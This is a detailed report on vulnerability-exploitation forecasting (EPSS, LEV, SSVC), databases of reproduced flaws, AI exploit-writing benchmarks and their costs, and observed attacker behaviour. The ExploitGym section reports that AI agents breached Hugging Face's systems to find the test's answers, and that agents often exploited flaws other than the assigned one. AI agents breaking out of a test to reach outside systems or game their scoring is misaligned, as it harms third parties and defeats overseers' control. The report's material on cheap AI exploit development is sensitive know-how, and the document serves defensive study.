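If the last window is shorter than 30 days, LEV reduces its score in proportion. A CVE that scored 0.02 in twelve windows in a row has a LEV of 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%. CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plugin, never scored above 0.16, but after 20 windows its LEV was 70%. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to turn a single 30-day score into a yearly one.

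The multiplication treats the windows as independent, but attackers often use the same vulnerability month after month. Suppose 100 vulnerabilities each score 0.02 every month for a year, and attackers use two of them each month. If they pick two at random every time, they will have used about 21 or 22 by the end of the year, as LEV predicts. If they use the same two all year, they will have used only two, and LEV's estimate will be more than ten times too high.

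The sensor data suggest that many of the same vulnerabilities are attacked repeatedly. The sensors recorded attacks on 12,243 different vulnerabilities in six and a half years, and on almost 8,000 in December 2022 alone. Many of these probably have scores close to 1 every month, which LEV handles well. The data therefore don't show how large LEV's error is for vulnerabilities with low scores.

Mell and Spring argue that LEV is a lower bound because EPSS ignores past attacks, so its score is too low for a vulnerability that attackers have already used. The score is probably too low in that case, but the LEV formula requires the chance of a first attack on a vulnerability that has had none, and for those the score is probably too high. Mell and Spring do list dependence between windows as a possible source of error. Errors in EPSS also carry over into LEV. If the true monthly chance in the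 first example were 0.01, LEV should be about 11%.

The margin of error is unknown, because Mell and Spring had no suitable attack data to test LEV against. They compared it with the KEV catalogue, and a list of every CVE with an LEV of at least 10% included at most 60% of the catalogue's entries. They therefore recommend LEV as a supplement to such catalogues. Several hundred CVEs have an LEV of almost 100%, and many of these are missing from the catalogues they examined. Checking the missing ones by hand could reveal gaps with little effort, even if LEV is often too high.

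### Predicting a working exploit

Attackers need a working exploit before they can use a vulnerability. In *Expected Exploitability* (2021), Suciu, Nelson and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Arizona State University therefore tried to predict whether anyone would develop a functional exploit. They defined this as an exploit that achieves the full harm the vulnerability makes possible. A published proof of concept often does much less and may only crash the program.

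Predicting whether a functional exploit will be developed differs from predicting real attacks, as EPSS does. The team found evidence of functional exploits for 32,093 vulnerabilities, but evidence of real attacks for only 4,084. Whether attackers use an exploit also depends on what they want, how well their targets are defended and how quickly organisations patch. A forecast of functional exploits could warn of attacks that nobody has yet tried, but it would also flag many vulnerabilities that attackers never use.

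Earlier systems mostly checked whether a proof of concept existed, which caused many false alarms. Suciu and colleagues also analysed the complexity of the proof-of-concept code, the words it contained, and technical articles about the vulnerability. One month after disclosure, their system had a precision of 86%, compared with 49% for existing methods.

Some of that gain may come from recognising exploits that already existed, which is useful but easier than predicting new ones. The team's collection of proofs of concept included functional exploits from Metasploit, a penetration-testing toolkit, and these are written in the programming language Ruby. Of the vulnerabilities with a proof of concept in Ruby, 92% had a functional exploit.

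The team also studied label errors, which affect EPSS too. A researcher can prove that a vulnerability is exploitable by writing an exploit, but it is very hard to prove that nobody could write one. A "no exploit" label may therefore mean that the exploit is secret or that nobody has written it yet. Each source of evidence has its own gaps. Symantec's records, for example, would not include Linux exploits, because its products did not cover Linux.

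Suciu and colleagues tested whether the presence of an exploit in each of 12 sources was statistically related to eight features, which were six weakness types and two operating systems. Every source showed a relationship with at least four of them. They take this as evidence of bias, but even a complete and accurate source would show a relationship if people write more exploits for Windows than for Linux. The Symantec example is more convincing because the reason for the gap is known. The team's training method allows for missing labels, and its performance barely changed when evidence of about 20% of the exploits was missing.

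### Objections to EPSS

The sensors mostly monitor internet-facing company networks, so they detect few attacks on cars, medical devices or industrial equipment. They also detect little of what an intruder does after getting into a machine. Some of the recorded activity comes from researchers, and Jacobs and colleagues can't reliably separate it from real attacks. They argue that the data are still representative of mass attacks over the internet. That is plausible, but a low score should not reassure an organisation that expects a targeted attack. The Cyentia Institute's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* finds that KEV entries with low scores are more likely to require local access to a machine, which is consistent with the sensors missing much of what happens after a break-in. The data added in version 4 may narrow this gap.

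EPSS can't warn of a zero-day attack if the flaw has no CVE identifier, and it can be late for known vulnerabilities too. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* identifies 21 KEV entries whose scores rose only after CISA had listed them. The company concludes that EPSS reacts to attention and does not discover risk. Its sample contains only KEV entries, so it omits the thousands of other vulnerabilities that the sensors record attacks on. No forecast based on published records could have preceded the attacks on every entry, because attackers often use a flaw on or before the day of disclosure. FIRST largely accepts the objection. It calls EPSS "pre-threat intelligence" and tells users to rely on evidence of an attack whenever they have it.

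A newer problem is that NIST no longer enriches every record in the NVD, which supplied at least 1,299 of the 1,477 inputs in version 3. Most of those inputs only identify a vendor, and the most influential ones come from elsewhere, so missing enrichment is less of a danger than the count suggests. Since version 4, EPSS has also used severity scores and product names from CNAs and other contributors to the CVE record when the NVD has none. The model will still have less information about a record if no source provides them. Empirical Security doesn't say in its announcements how accurate EPSS is for such records.

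EPSS also doesn't account for how an organisation uses the software. The thumbnail flaw would have the same score for the shop's photo service and its invoice service, even though the flawed code is unreachable in the invoice service. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) adds that EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do. This limits what the score means but doesn't make it wrong, and FIRST warns against treating EPSS as a complete measure of risk. After checking reachability, the shop could set aside the invoice service's alert and use EPSS to rank the rest.

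AI may change which vulnerabilities attackers choose, and this is the hardest objection to test. EPSS relies heavily on public exploit code, partly because writing an exploit has usually taken time and skill. If attackers can produce their own exploits with little of either, they may use many vulnerabilities that have no public exploit code, and EPSS would give these low scores. Public sites could also fill with model-written exploit code that nobody uses, which would make the presence of public code less informative.

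Retraining can correct for such changes, but only after the sensors have recorded enough attacks of the new kind. Version 3 lost only a little accuracy in two years, but that was before the models of April 2026. Empirical Security (2026) says it trained version 5 partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind", a reference to Claude Mythos Preview. A test on data from early May can't show whether this worked, since attackers had little time by then to change their habits. A better test would compare version 5's scores from June with the attacks recorded in the following months.

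Outsiders can download the daily scores and check them against their own attack records, but they can't inspect the model or its training data. FIRST says its commercial partners asked it not to share the data. In 2022 a member of the EPSS group complained in a post for CERT/CC that even members had no formal oversight of the model's development, and that the donated data could disappear at any time. Empirical Security's support may have made EPSS more stable since then, but it also makes EPSS more dependent on one company.

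### SSVC: an action instead of a probability

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree written by people. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, the tree's questions cover the likelihood of exploitation, current attacks, severity and how exposed the system is. Each combination of answers leads to a decision, such as fixing the flaw immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. The questions depend on who is using the tree. For instance, a software vendor deciding whether to write a patch would consider the effect on its customers, while the shop would consider its own systems.

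SSVC could treat the shop's two services differently. In June the photo service is open to the internet and a proof of concept exists, so the tree's decision might be to patch it ahead of schedule, while the invoice service could wait for routine maintenance. The honeypot attack in August would change the answer about current attacks, and the decision for the photo service might become "immediately". EPSS would give both services the same score throughout, and the honeypot sighting would not directly change that score.

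An engineer can see which answers led to an SSVC decision, which is much harder with the many trees in EPSS. But the SSVC tree can still be wrong, because the people who write it have to judge which combinations of answers are urgent. Somebody also has to answer the questions for each vulnerability and system, although databases can supply some answers automatically. If 500 vulnerabilities end up in the same category, SSVC does not rank them. The engineer could use EPSS scores to rank them, or to answer the SSVC question about the likelihood of exploitation.

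## Databases of reproduced vulnerabilities and the measured cost of exploitation

EPSS and SSVC rank CVE records without testing whether the flaws are real. JFrog exposed several invented SQLite flaws by running their supposed proofs of concept. Researchers now maintain collections of thousands of vulnerabilities that anyone can reproduce and check in the same way. They use these collections to test security tools and to measure how often and at what cost AI agents can turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

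### Why researchers keep flaws in runnable form

A CVE record is only a description, and it can give the wrong version or the wrong fix, or describe a flaw that doesn't exist. Reproducing the flaw in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine with no connection to other systems, confirms that it exists.

An entry in such a collection generally contains the vulnerable version of the software, everything needed to build it, an input that triggers the flaw, and an automatic check that the flaw occurred. Many entries also include the fixed version. An entry for the thumbnail library would contain the March version, the researcher's malformed picture, and the June version. Anyone could then confirm that the picture crashes the March version but not the June one.

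A failed attempt to reproduce a vulnerability proves much less than a successful one, because the record may be wrong or the rebuilt software may differ from the original in a small but important way. Old software is hard to rebuild because the components it depends on change or disappear. In *ARVO*, Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2024) found that existing tools could not build 63% of the old vulnerable versions they tried.

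Reproducing flaws by hand is slow. One earlier team spent more than 3,600 hours on memory flaws. Mei and colleagues say that the team reproduced 368 of them, while Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, say that it tried 368 and reproduced 54.9%. Each reproduced flaw took about 10 hours by the first account, or about 18 by the second.

### ARVO

Mei and colleagues automated this work for flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found. They reproduced 6,138 flaws in 311 projects, 81% of those they attempted. All are in C or C++ programs, and almost all are memory errors that make the program crash.

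Running the old versions showed that 1,518 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records (14.5%) were wrong about something, such as the crash or the fix. More than 300 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had marked as fixed were still present in the current software, and the team reported them. OSS-Fuzz stops keeping a report private once the flaw is marked as fixed, so some of these flaws may have become public while still open to attack.

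ARVO also identifies the commit that fixed each flaw. It rebuilds versions between one that crashes and a later one that doesn't, and searches for the first that no longer crashes. Testing the middle commit and discarding half each time would narrow 1,000 commits to one in about ten tests. Of the commits ARVO located, 89.4% were correct. The method can pick the wrong commit when an unrelated change stops the test input from reaching the flaw, which ends the crash but leaves the flaw in place. Crash tests are still better evidence of a fix than words like "security" in developers' notes, so ARVO could supply cleaner training labels for classifiers.

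### CVE-GENIE and NICE

ARVO would not help with the mistake on the shop's order page, because that mistake never causes a crash. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) built CVE-GENIE, a system of language-model agents that handles many more kinds of flaw than ARVO does. They gave it 841 CVE records published between June 2024 and May 2025. It reproduced 428 (51%), in 267 projects and 22 programming languages, and produced a working exploit and an automatic check for each.

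The average cost was $2.77 per CVE. If that average covers all 841 attempts, each successful reproduction cost about $5.40. Both figures are far less than 10 or more hours of an expert's time would cost, although the experts worked on a different set of flaws. Some public advisories already contained a proof of concept that the system could copy, so the 51% success rate doesn't measure how often it could exploit a flaw from a description alone.

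People who receive an exploit also need to be able to judge it without studying its code, so Nguyen and colleagues designed NICE. A computer uses a short text file, called a NICE "recipe", to build the vulnerable system, run a test and check a simple statement about the result, for example that an ordinary user now has an administrator's rights. A reviewer only has to agree that this should have been impossible. The recipe should give the same result years later, and it is much smaller than a copy of the whole system.

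The public NICE archive contains 56 flaws. A language model wrote some of the recipes, and people reviewed those before adding them. In a test on 110 CVEs, the automated process produced a valid recipe for 54.5% at an average cost of $0.73 per CVE. These results can't be used to rank NICE above CVE-GENIE, because NICE starts from public proofs of concept and the two teams used different CVEs.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest attaching recipes to vulnerability reports. This might have stopped the SQLite batch, since MITRE could have run a recipe for each supposed flaw without knowing anything about SQLite's code. But a recipe checks only the result. If the recipe's author set up the test system carelessly, an ordinary user might gain administrator rights for a reason unrelated to the reported flaw. A person would still have to read the set-up, which is easier than reading an exploit but takes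 time that many CNAs don't have.

### Who benefits from a public collection

Developers of fuzzers and patching systems need real flaws to test their tools on, and several teams in the AI Cyber Challenge used ARVO as a benchmark. Students can practise on an isolated copy of the vulnerable software without touching anyone's live system. But an attacker can use the same material against any organisation that hasn't installed the fix. Patching is slow, so many organisations will still be exposed to any recent flaw.

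The collections differ in how much they would help an attacker. Most of ARVO's inputs only make a program crash, and going from a crash to control of a machine takes a lot more work. CVE-GENIE's entries include exploits, though some only stop a program from working. NICE packages exploits that anyone could already download, so an attacker would gain mostly convenience from it.

All three teams published their results. Mei and colleagues released their software, data and 12,276 ready-built containers for other researchers to build on. Ullah and colleagues released their system, dataset and full logs of the agents' actions, although they note that people often keep exploit code confidential for ethical reasons. They present the release as a lasting contribution to research, which lacks good data on real flaws.

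The best argument for publishing reproduced vulnerabilities is that the flaws were already public. An attacker can learn about most of them from the advisory or the patch, while a researcher without a shared collection has to spend days rebuilding old software. The argument against is that a finished exploit saves attackers work too. Public exploit code was the most informative group of inputs in EPSS, which suggests that attackers favour flaws with published exploits. But this is only a correlation, and researchers may write more exploits for the flaws that attackers would have chosen anyway.

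Releasing the CVE-GENIE system probably mattered more than releasing its dataset. The flaws in the dataset become less useful to attackers as organisations patch them, but an attacker could run the system on a CVE record published today. A defender could do the same to check whether a new record is genuine. Withholding the system would have slowed both sides, though probably not for long, given how much general-purpose models have improved since 2025.

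### ExploitGym

In 2024, Fang and colleagues reported that an agent built on GPT-4 could exploit most of a small set of known vulnerabilities when given their CVE descriptions. The study was an early warning, but it was too small to show how this ability varied across kinds of software. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) tested seven models on 898 real vulnerabilities, including some in the most carefully defended software in common use.

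Of these flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs (which the paper calls "userspace" software) from 161 projects, such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL. Another 185 are in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs scripts from web pages, and 193 are in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The userspace flaws come mainly from *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that draws on ARVO and contains 1,507 flaws in 188 projects.

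Each agent received the software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It had two hours to produce an exploit that ran code without permission, and had to prove it by retrieving a secret value from a protected place. A separate model then judged whether the agent had used that flaw. For the main test, the team switched off some standard defences, such as placing a program's memory at random locations to make it harder for an attacker to predict where anything is.

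Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%), GPT-5.4 on 54, and the other four models on at most 15 each. Epoch AI points out that several earlier benchmarks hid the differences between the leading models because scores were already close to the maximum.

The best models succeeded about as often on V8 tasks as on userspace ones, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder to exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 21% of the tasks in each group, and GPT-5.5 on 15% of the V8 tasks and 14% of the userspace ones. Both models had fewer successes on V8 mainly because it has fewer tasks. The models differed more on the kernel, where GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 12, and no other model exploited more than one.

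The team then switched the defences on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157, GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120 and GPT-5.4 on 3 of its 54. The other models failed on all of theirs. These lower numbers are a better guide to real attacks, because most up-to-date systems have such defences. They may still overstate success against V8, because the test ran V8 on its own and a real browser adds further barriers.

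Some features of the test may have favoured Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that all models received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say Mythos Preview also had a file of additional instructions. It isn't clear how much these helped. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials itself, and a Claude model was their only judge, whereas two models from different companies judged most of the other trials. When people checked the Claude model's judgements of 58 attempts, they found two mistakes, both cases where it had accepted an exploit of the wrong flaw. At that rate, about five of the 157 successes would be wrong, which is too few to explain the lead over GPT-5.5.

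Agents often retrieved the secret by using a flaw other than the one they were assigned, in 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 retrievals and 90 of GPT-5.5's 210. An automatic check of the result would have counted all of these as reproductions of the assigned flaw, a weakness that also affects NICE.

When defenders use a model to decide what to patch, its conclusion that a flaw is not exploitable is weak evidence unless the model is also good at exploitation. Weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after reaching that conclusion. Many of these verdicts may have been right, since some of the flaws probably can't be exploited. But across all runs, including some with a six-hour limit, the models together exploited 239 different flaws, and Opus 4.7 exploited only seven.

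A test like this also needs to reliably isolate agents from outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while running ExploitGym. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges the breach, and Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for the test's answers.

Scores have risen quickly since May. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a success rate of 42.4% for that model, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for a version of Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. On 898 tasks, 42.4% would be about 381 successes, far more than the 239 flaws that the models in the May study exploited between them. OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own two models, so the results aren't directly comparable with May's, though it says the limit makes little difference.

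Old flaws can also inflate a model's score if they were in its training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a separate test with 41 older V8 flaws. OpenAI then made a version with 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026, and the model's score fell to 39%. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, which would explain part of the fall. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the same new flaws, or 11.5% with looser limits. The improvement between the two models is therefore probably real, even if 100% overstates what GPT-6 Astra could do with a newly disclosed flaw.

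### What a successful exploit costs

The average cost of a successful exploit is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $20 and 5% of attempts succeed, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average, so each success costs $400. At a 25% success rate, the attacker needs four attempts on average, and the cost falls to $80. A model that succeeds more often can therefore make exploitation much cheaper even if the price of each attempt stays the same.

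The table applies this formula to the ExploitGym results from May that were obtained with the defences off. Wang and colleagues estimated the cost of each attempt but gave no estimate for Mythos Preview.

| Model | Successes out of 898 | Average cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $25.43 | $423 |
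| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $3.40 | $436 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost $22.99 each on average. This figure excludes the money spent on 778 failed attempts. Including that money makes the cost per exploit about eleven times higher.

Cost per success can also make a weak model look good. Opus 4.7 appears almost as economical as GPT-5.4 because it stopped trying early and so spent little on each failure. But it exploited only 7 flaws, compared with 54 for GPT-5.4, and an attacker could not have obtained the other exploits from Opus 4.7 just by spending more. The formula gives an average across many flaws. If a particular flaw is beyond a model's ability, or cannot be exploited at all, further attempts only add to the cost.

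If GPT-5.5's attempts had cost the same with the defences on, and only the 21 exploits that survived had worked, each of those would have cost about $1,480. For an attacker who didn't mind which flaw worked, all 210 of GPT-5.5's retrievals with the defences off would count, lowering the cost per success from $259 to about $148.

These figures leave out part of the cost of a real attack. ExploitGym gave each agent a target, a known flaw in it and an input that triggered the flaw. Somebody attacking the online shop would first have to choose it, learn that it uses the thumbnail library, get a file to the flawed code and then avoid detection. Agents in the benchmark could reset the target and try again, but a failed attempt on the shop might crash the photo service and alert its engineers. Cheng and colleagues note that a real attacker may get only one try, which makes a reliable exploit much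 more valuable than one that works occasionally.

The team also obtained these figures with safeguards disabled, under programmes for approved researchers. OpenAI's normal filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5 under the standard prompt. For an attacker without such access, the cost could be much higher, or could depend on what an open-weight model can do. GLM-5.1, the open-weight model in the table, was the least successful of the seven in May.

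Cheng and colleagues expect models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months of May 2026, and think that writing exploits will then take dramatically less expertise. The benchmarks partly support the prediction about expertise, because the models wrote their exploits without human help. But experts had already chosen the flaws, built the test systems and supplied the triggering inputs, so the results don't show what someone without these skills could achieve.

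### A reporter's first vulnerability

Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, described in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how he used two free language models to find a flaw in a plugin, an add-on for the website software WordPress. The plugin had more than 40,000 active installations when the article appeared in November 2026. The flaw could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to a website.

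He spent six hours on the search, the testing and the report. A third party validated the flaw within a day of receiving the report, and the flaw now has a CVE identifier. The validation matters more than the identifier, because an invented flaw can get an identifier too.

The case shows that someone who can't write code can now find a real flaw in widely used software without paying for a model. Otto knew more than most beginners, because he writes about security and has a basic understanding of how people find and report flaws. He also followed a model's advice to look at plugins, where over 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities occur. His task was much easier than finding a flaw in a kernel or a browser.

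Otto concludes that for many kinds of bug "the barrier for discovery has disappeared", and that thousands of other people must be learning the same thing. One success can't establish either claim. We don't know how many beginners have tried this and found nothing, or sent a maintainer a false report, and a reporter who had failed would have been less likely to write about it. Without a success rate, we can't calculate a cost per success, even though the models were free.

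Finding a flaw also takes different skills from exploiting one. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 5 improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Otto's experience is therefore better evidence about who can report flaws than about who can exploit them. To test properly how much skill still matters, researchers would need to give a large group of beginners and a group of experts the same models, software and time, then count the real flaws and false reports from each group.

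## What attackers have been seen to do

Models have made vulnerabilities much easier to find, and in laboratory tests they turn a growing share of known flaws into working exploits. It is harder to tell how much attackers have gained from this. VulnCheck's figures, which stop at the end of June 2026, show a small rise in the number of exploited flaws and no clear sign that attackers prefer flaws found with AI. Google's figures, which run to the end of August, show a much larger rise.

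### Fourteen of 1,061

VulnCheck keeps a larger catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities than CISA does. For its report on the first half of 2026, it compared this catalogue with two lists of flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery. One was Garrity's count of CVEs that credit Anthropic, and the other came from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws on these lists, or 1.3%. VulnCheck puts the general rate for the same six months at 1.4%, and sees no sign that AI-found flaws are more likely to be attacked than others.

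With only 14 cases, chance could have changed the result a good deal. The Wilson interval is a standard way to allow for this. If attackers have exploited a share p of n flaws, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

For 14 of 1,061 AI-credited flaws, the confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 2.2%. If the general rate is 1.4%, this rules out attackers using AI-credited flaws twice as often as others, but not 50% more often or 40% less often.

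The 1.4% is a questionable benchmark, though. VulnCheck divided the 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in those six months by the number of CVE records published in the same months, which must have been about 35,000. But 148 of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a year, so they aren't among the 35,000. The AI-credited flaws are probably mostly recent, so comparing them with other recent flaws would be fairer. Attackers used about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication, or 0.6% of the new records. Later attacks would raise that rate to about 1% at most, because only 347 of the 495 flaws were a year old or less. Attackers may therefore have used AI-credited flaws about twice as often as other new ones, or the difference may be due to chance.

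The interval also does not account for how the flaws got onto the lists. The lists include only flaws that somebody disclosed and credited to AI, and researchers may have used their models on software that attackers already cared about.

In November, VulnCheck counted 442 flaws found by Anthropic, of which 2 had been exploited. The same calculation gives a range of 0.1% to 1.6%, so two cases are too few to show that attackers use Anthropic's finds less than other flaws. In July, Garrity had counted only 126 CVEs from Project Glasswing, which suggests that most of the 442 had been public for a few months at most.

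### Newer flaws, but fewer first-day attacks

VulnCheck found that the median time from the publication of a CVE record to the first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Yet the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before publication day also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. The underlying counts explain how both changes are possible.

| Time from CVE publication to first known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
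|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The top row includes two flaws in each period that had no published record yet. The top two rows together give the share of flaws attackers used by day 31, which was 38.0% in 2025 and 38.6% in 2026. The median fell mainly because flaws more than a year old made up less of the total. If attackers switch from five-year-old flaws to six-month-old ones, the median falls even if they are no faster at using new flaws.

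However, the number of flaws in the 1-to-31-day row rose from about 7 a month to between 12 and 13, while the number in the top row fell from 21 a month to 19. Part of this change may come from how the flaws were dated. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses a flaw's publication date to stand for the day defenders learn of it. If CNAs published their records sooner, some flaws would move from the top row to the next, which could explain about two of the six extra flaws a month.

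VulnCheck emphasises the total for the first 31 days, which it calls steady, comparing roughly 200 CVEs in early 2026 with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. These must be half-year figures, since the table lists 336 for the whole of 2025. A steady total is good evidence that attacks had not grown as fast as discovery, because the number of new CVEs rose by 45% over the previous six months. VulnCheck also reports that the ratio of newly exploited flaws to new records peaked at 2.7% in late 2023, almost twice the latest figure.

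The total may still grow, because evidence of an attack often surfaces long afterwards. The period ended less than three months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, when few people had access to such a model. These six months are therefore more useful as a baseline than as a test of what such models let attackers do.

### Google's figures to the end of August

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, finds that AI is measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit vulnerabilities, and which types they find. Greig (2026) reports that attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

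The number of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month to about 18. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11. By subtraction, flaws that already had a patch when attackers first used them rose from about 2.5 a month to about 7. This fits VulnCheck's table, where the clearest growth is also in flaws that attackers used soon after publication.

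VulnCheck recorded far more flaws than Google, about 82 a month, partly because it accepts evidence from many sources (79 sources were the first to report at least one flaw). A third of the flaws it recorded were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and most of those were in WordPress plugins. Google's count also appears to leave out old flaws. A smaller count of recent flaws would change more if attackers started treating new disclosures differently, but it would also vary more from month to month by chance.

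Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and published proof-of-concept code to build exploits for known flaws faster. Greig's article presents this as a finding, but the passage it quotes says only that it is "possible". The suggestion is reasonable, but a count of exploited flaws can't show how attackers made their exploits.

The number of zero-days rose to 22 in August, compared with an average of about 9 in the other seven months. We would expect an increase like this if attackers had begun to find many flaws with AI, but one month is not enough to conclude that they have, because a single group can use several zero-days at once. The figures for September to November would show whether the increase lasted.

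Half of the flaws that Google judged likely to be AI discoveries let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of the likely AI discoveries as medium-risk and 39% as low-risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group with a higher rating, so the most dangerous flaws were about equally common in both. Google attributes much of the difference between the groups to researchers, who tend to point their AI agents at critical infrastructure.

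An AI agent made by Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven days. The attackers did not need AI to find the flaw, because it was already public. Google describes confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

### How an average can be minus seven days

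An estimate from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, sounds much worse than VulnCheck's. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

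*Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) describes an early version of the measurement, which counted the days from patch to first observed exploitation for 60 vulnerabilities. The number is negative if attackers used the flaw before the patch. The thumbnail library was fixed in June and attacked on a honeypot in August, so its time to exploit is about 60 days. If an investigator later found traces of an attack in April, the figure would change to about −60 days, although the attackers had done nothing new.

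The mean can therefore fall without attackers getting faster. Suppose attackers use every zero-day 20 days before its patch and every known flaw 20 days after. The mean is then 0 if half of the exploited flaws are zero-days, and −8 days if 70% are. In Mandiant's data, the share of zero-days rose from 58% in 2018 and 2019 to 70% in 2023. The mean also falls if vendors take longer to release patches. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* adds that many of the dates are estimates, and that companies have become better at detecting zero-days, which may have been just as common before.

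The average delay also depends on which flaws a study includes. The 2018–2019 study included flaws from 2010 and 2012 that nobody had seen attackers use until 2019. One flaw with a nine-year delay would add about 50 days to an average over 60 flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, the 2023 figure of five days came from 138 flaws that had all become public that year, so it could not include such long delays. This difference may explain part of the fall since 2018.

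Among flaws that attackers first used after the patch, the share attacked within a month fell slightly, from about 64% in 2018 and 2019 to 56% in 2023. The samples contained only about 25 and 41 such flaws, so the decline means little, but these figures are not evidence that the first month had become much more dangerous by 2023.

A third average comes from the security company Rapid7, which measures the time until CISA adds a flaw to its KEV catalogue.

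| Company | Start | End | Average | Latest annual figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch released | First known exploitation | Mean | −7 days |
| VulnCheck | CVE record published | First known exploitation | Median | 120 days |
| Rapid7 | CVE record published | CISA lists the flaw | Median | 5.0 days |

Rapid7's median was 8.5 days a year earlier. The median depends on how quickly both CISA and attackers act, and CISA lists far fewer flaws than VulnCheck.

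Mandiant's and VulnCheck's averages would differ even for the same flaws. Suppose attackers start using five flaws at −250, −70, 80, 95 and 110 days, counted from the release of each patch. The mean is −7 days and the median is 80. Two zero-days that went unnoticed for months pull the mean below zero, but the median would still be 80 if attackers had first used both only one day before the patch. A mean of −7 days therefore doesn't imply that attackers use most flaws before a patch exists. The share of flaws that attackers use within a week or a month is more informative than either average for a company deciding how fast to patch.

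Mandiant's figure is also poor evidence about AI because it covers 2025. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and technical failures.

### The criminal zero-day of May 2026

The best-known case of attackers using AI to find a flaw became public on 11 May. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who were planning a mass attack together and had an exploit for a zero-day in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. The exploit would have let someone with a valid password get past the tool's second login check. Google says this is the first time it has identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was created by AI.

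Google bases this belief on the exploit's code, which was written in a textbook style with many explanatory comments, detailed help menus and a made-up CVSS score for the flaw. Language models often add such things, but criminals have little reason to when they write a tool for their own use. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped discover the flaw and turn it into an exploit. It does not think the model was its own, Gemini.

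There is strong evidence that a model wrote much of the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google points out that the flaw was a mistake of logic, a kind that language models are increasingly good at spotting. Skilled human reviewers can spot such mistakes too, so the type of flaw doesn't show who found it.

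How much harm Google prevented is also uncertain. The company told the tool's developers about the flaw, and they have released a patch. Google says that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that mistakes in the criminals' code probably hindered it too. The planned attack might therefore have failed, or done less damage than the criminals hoped, even without Google's discovery.

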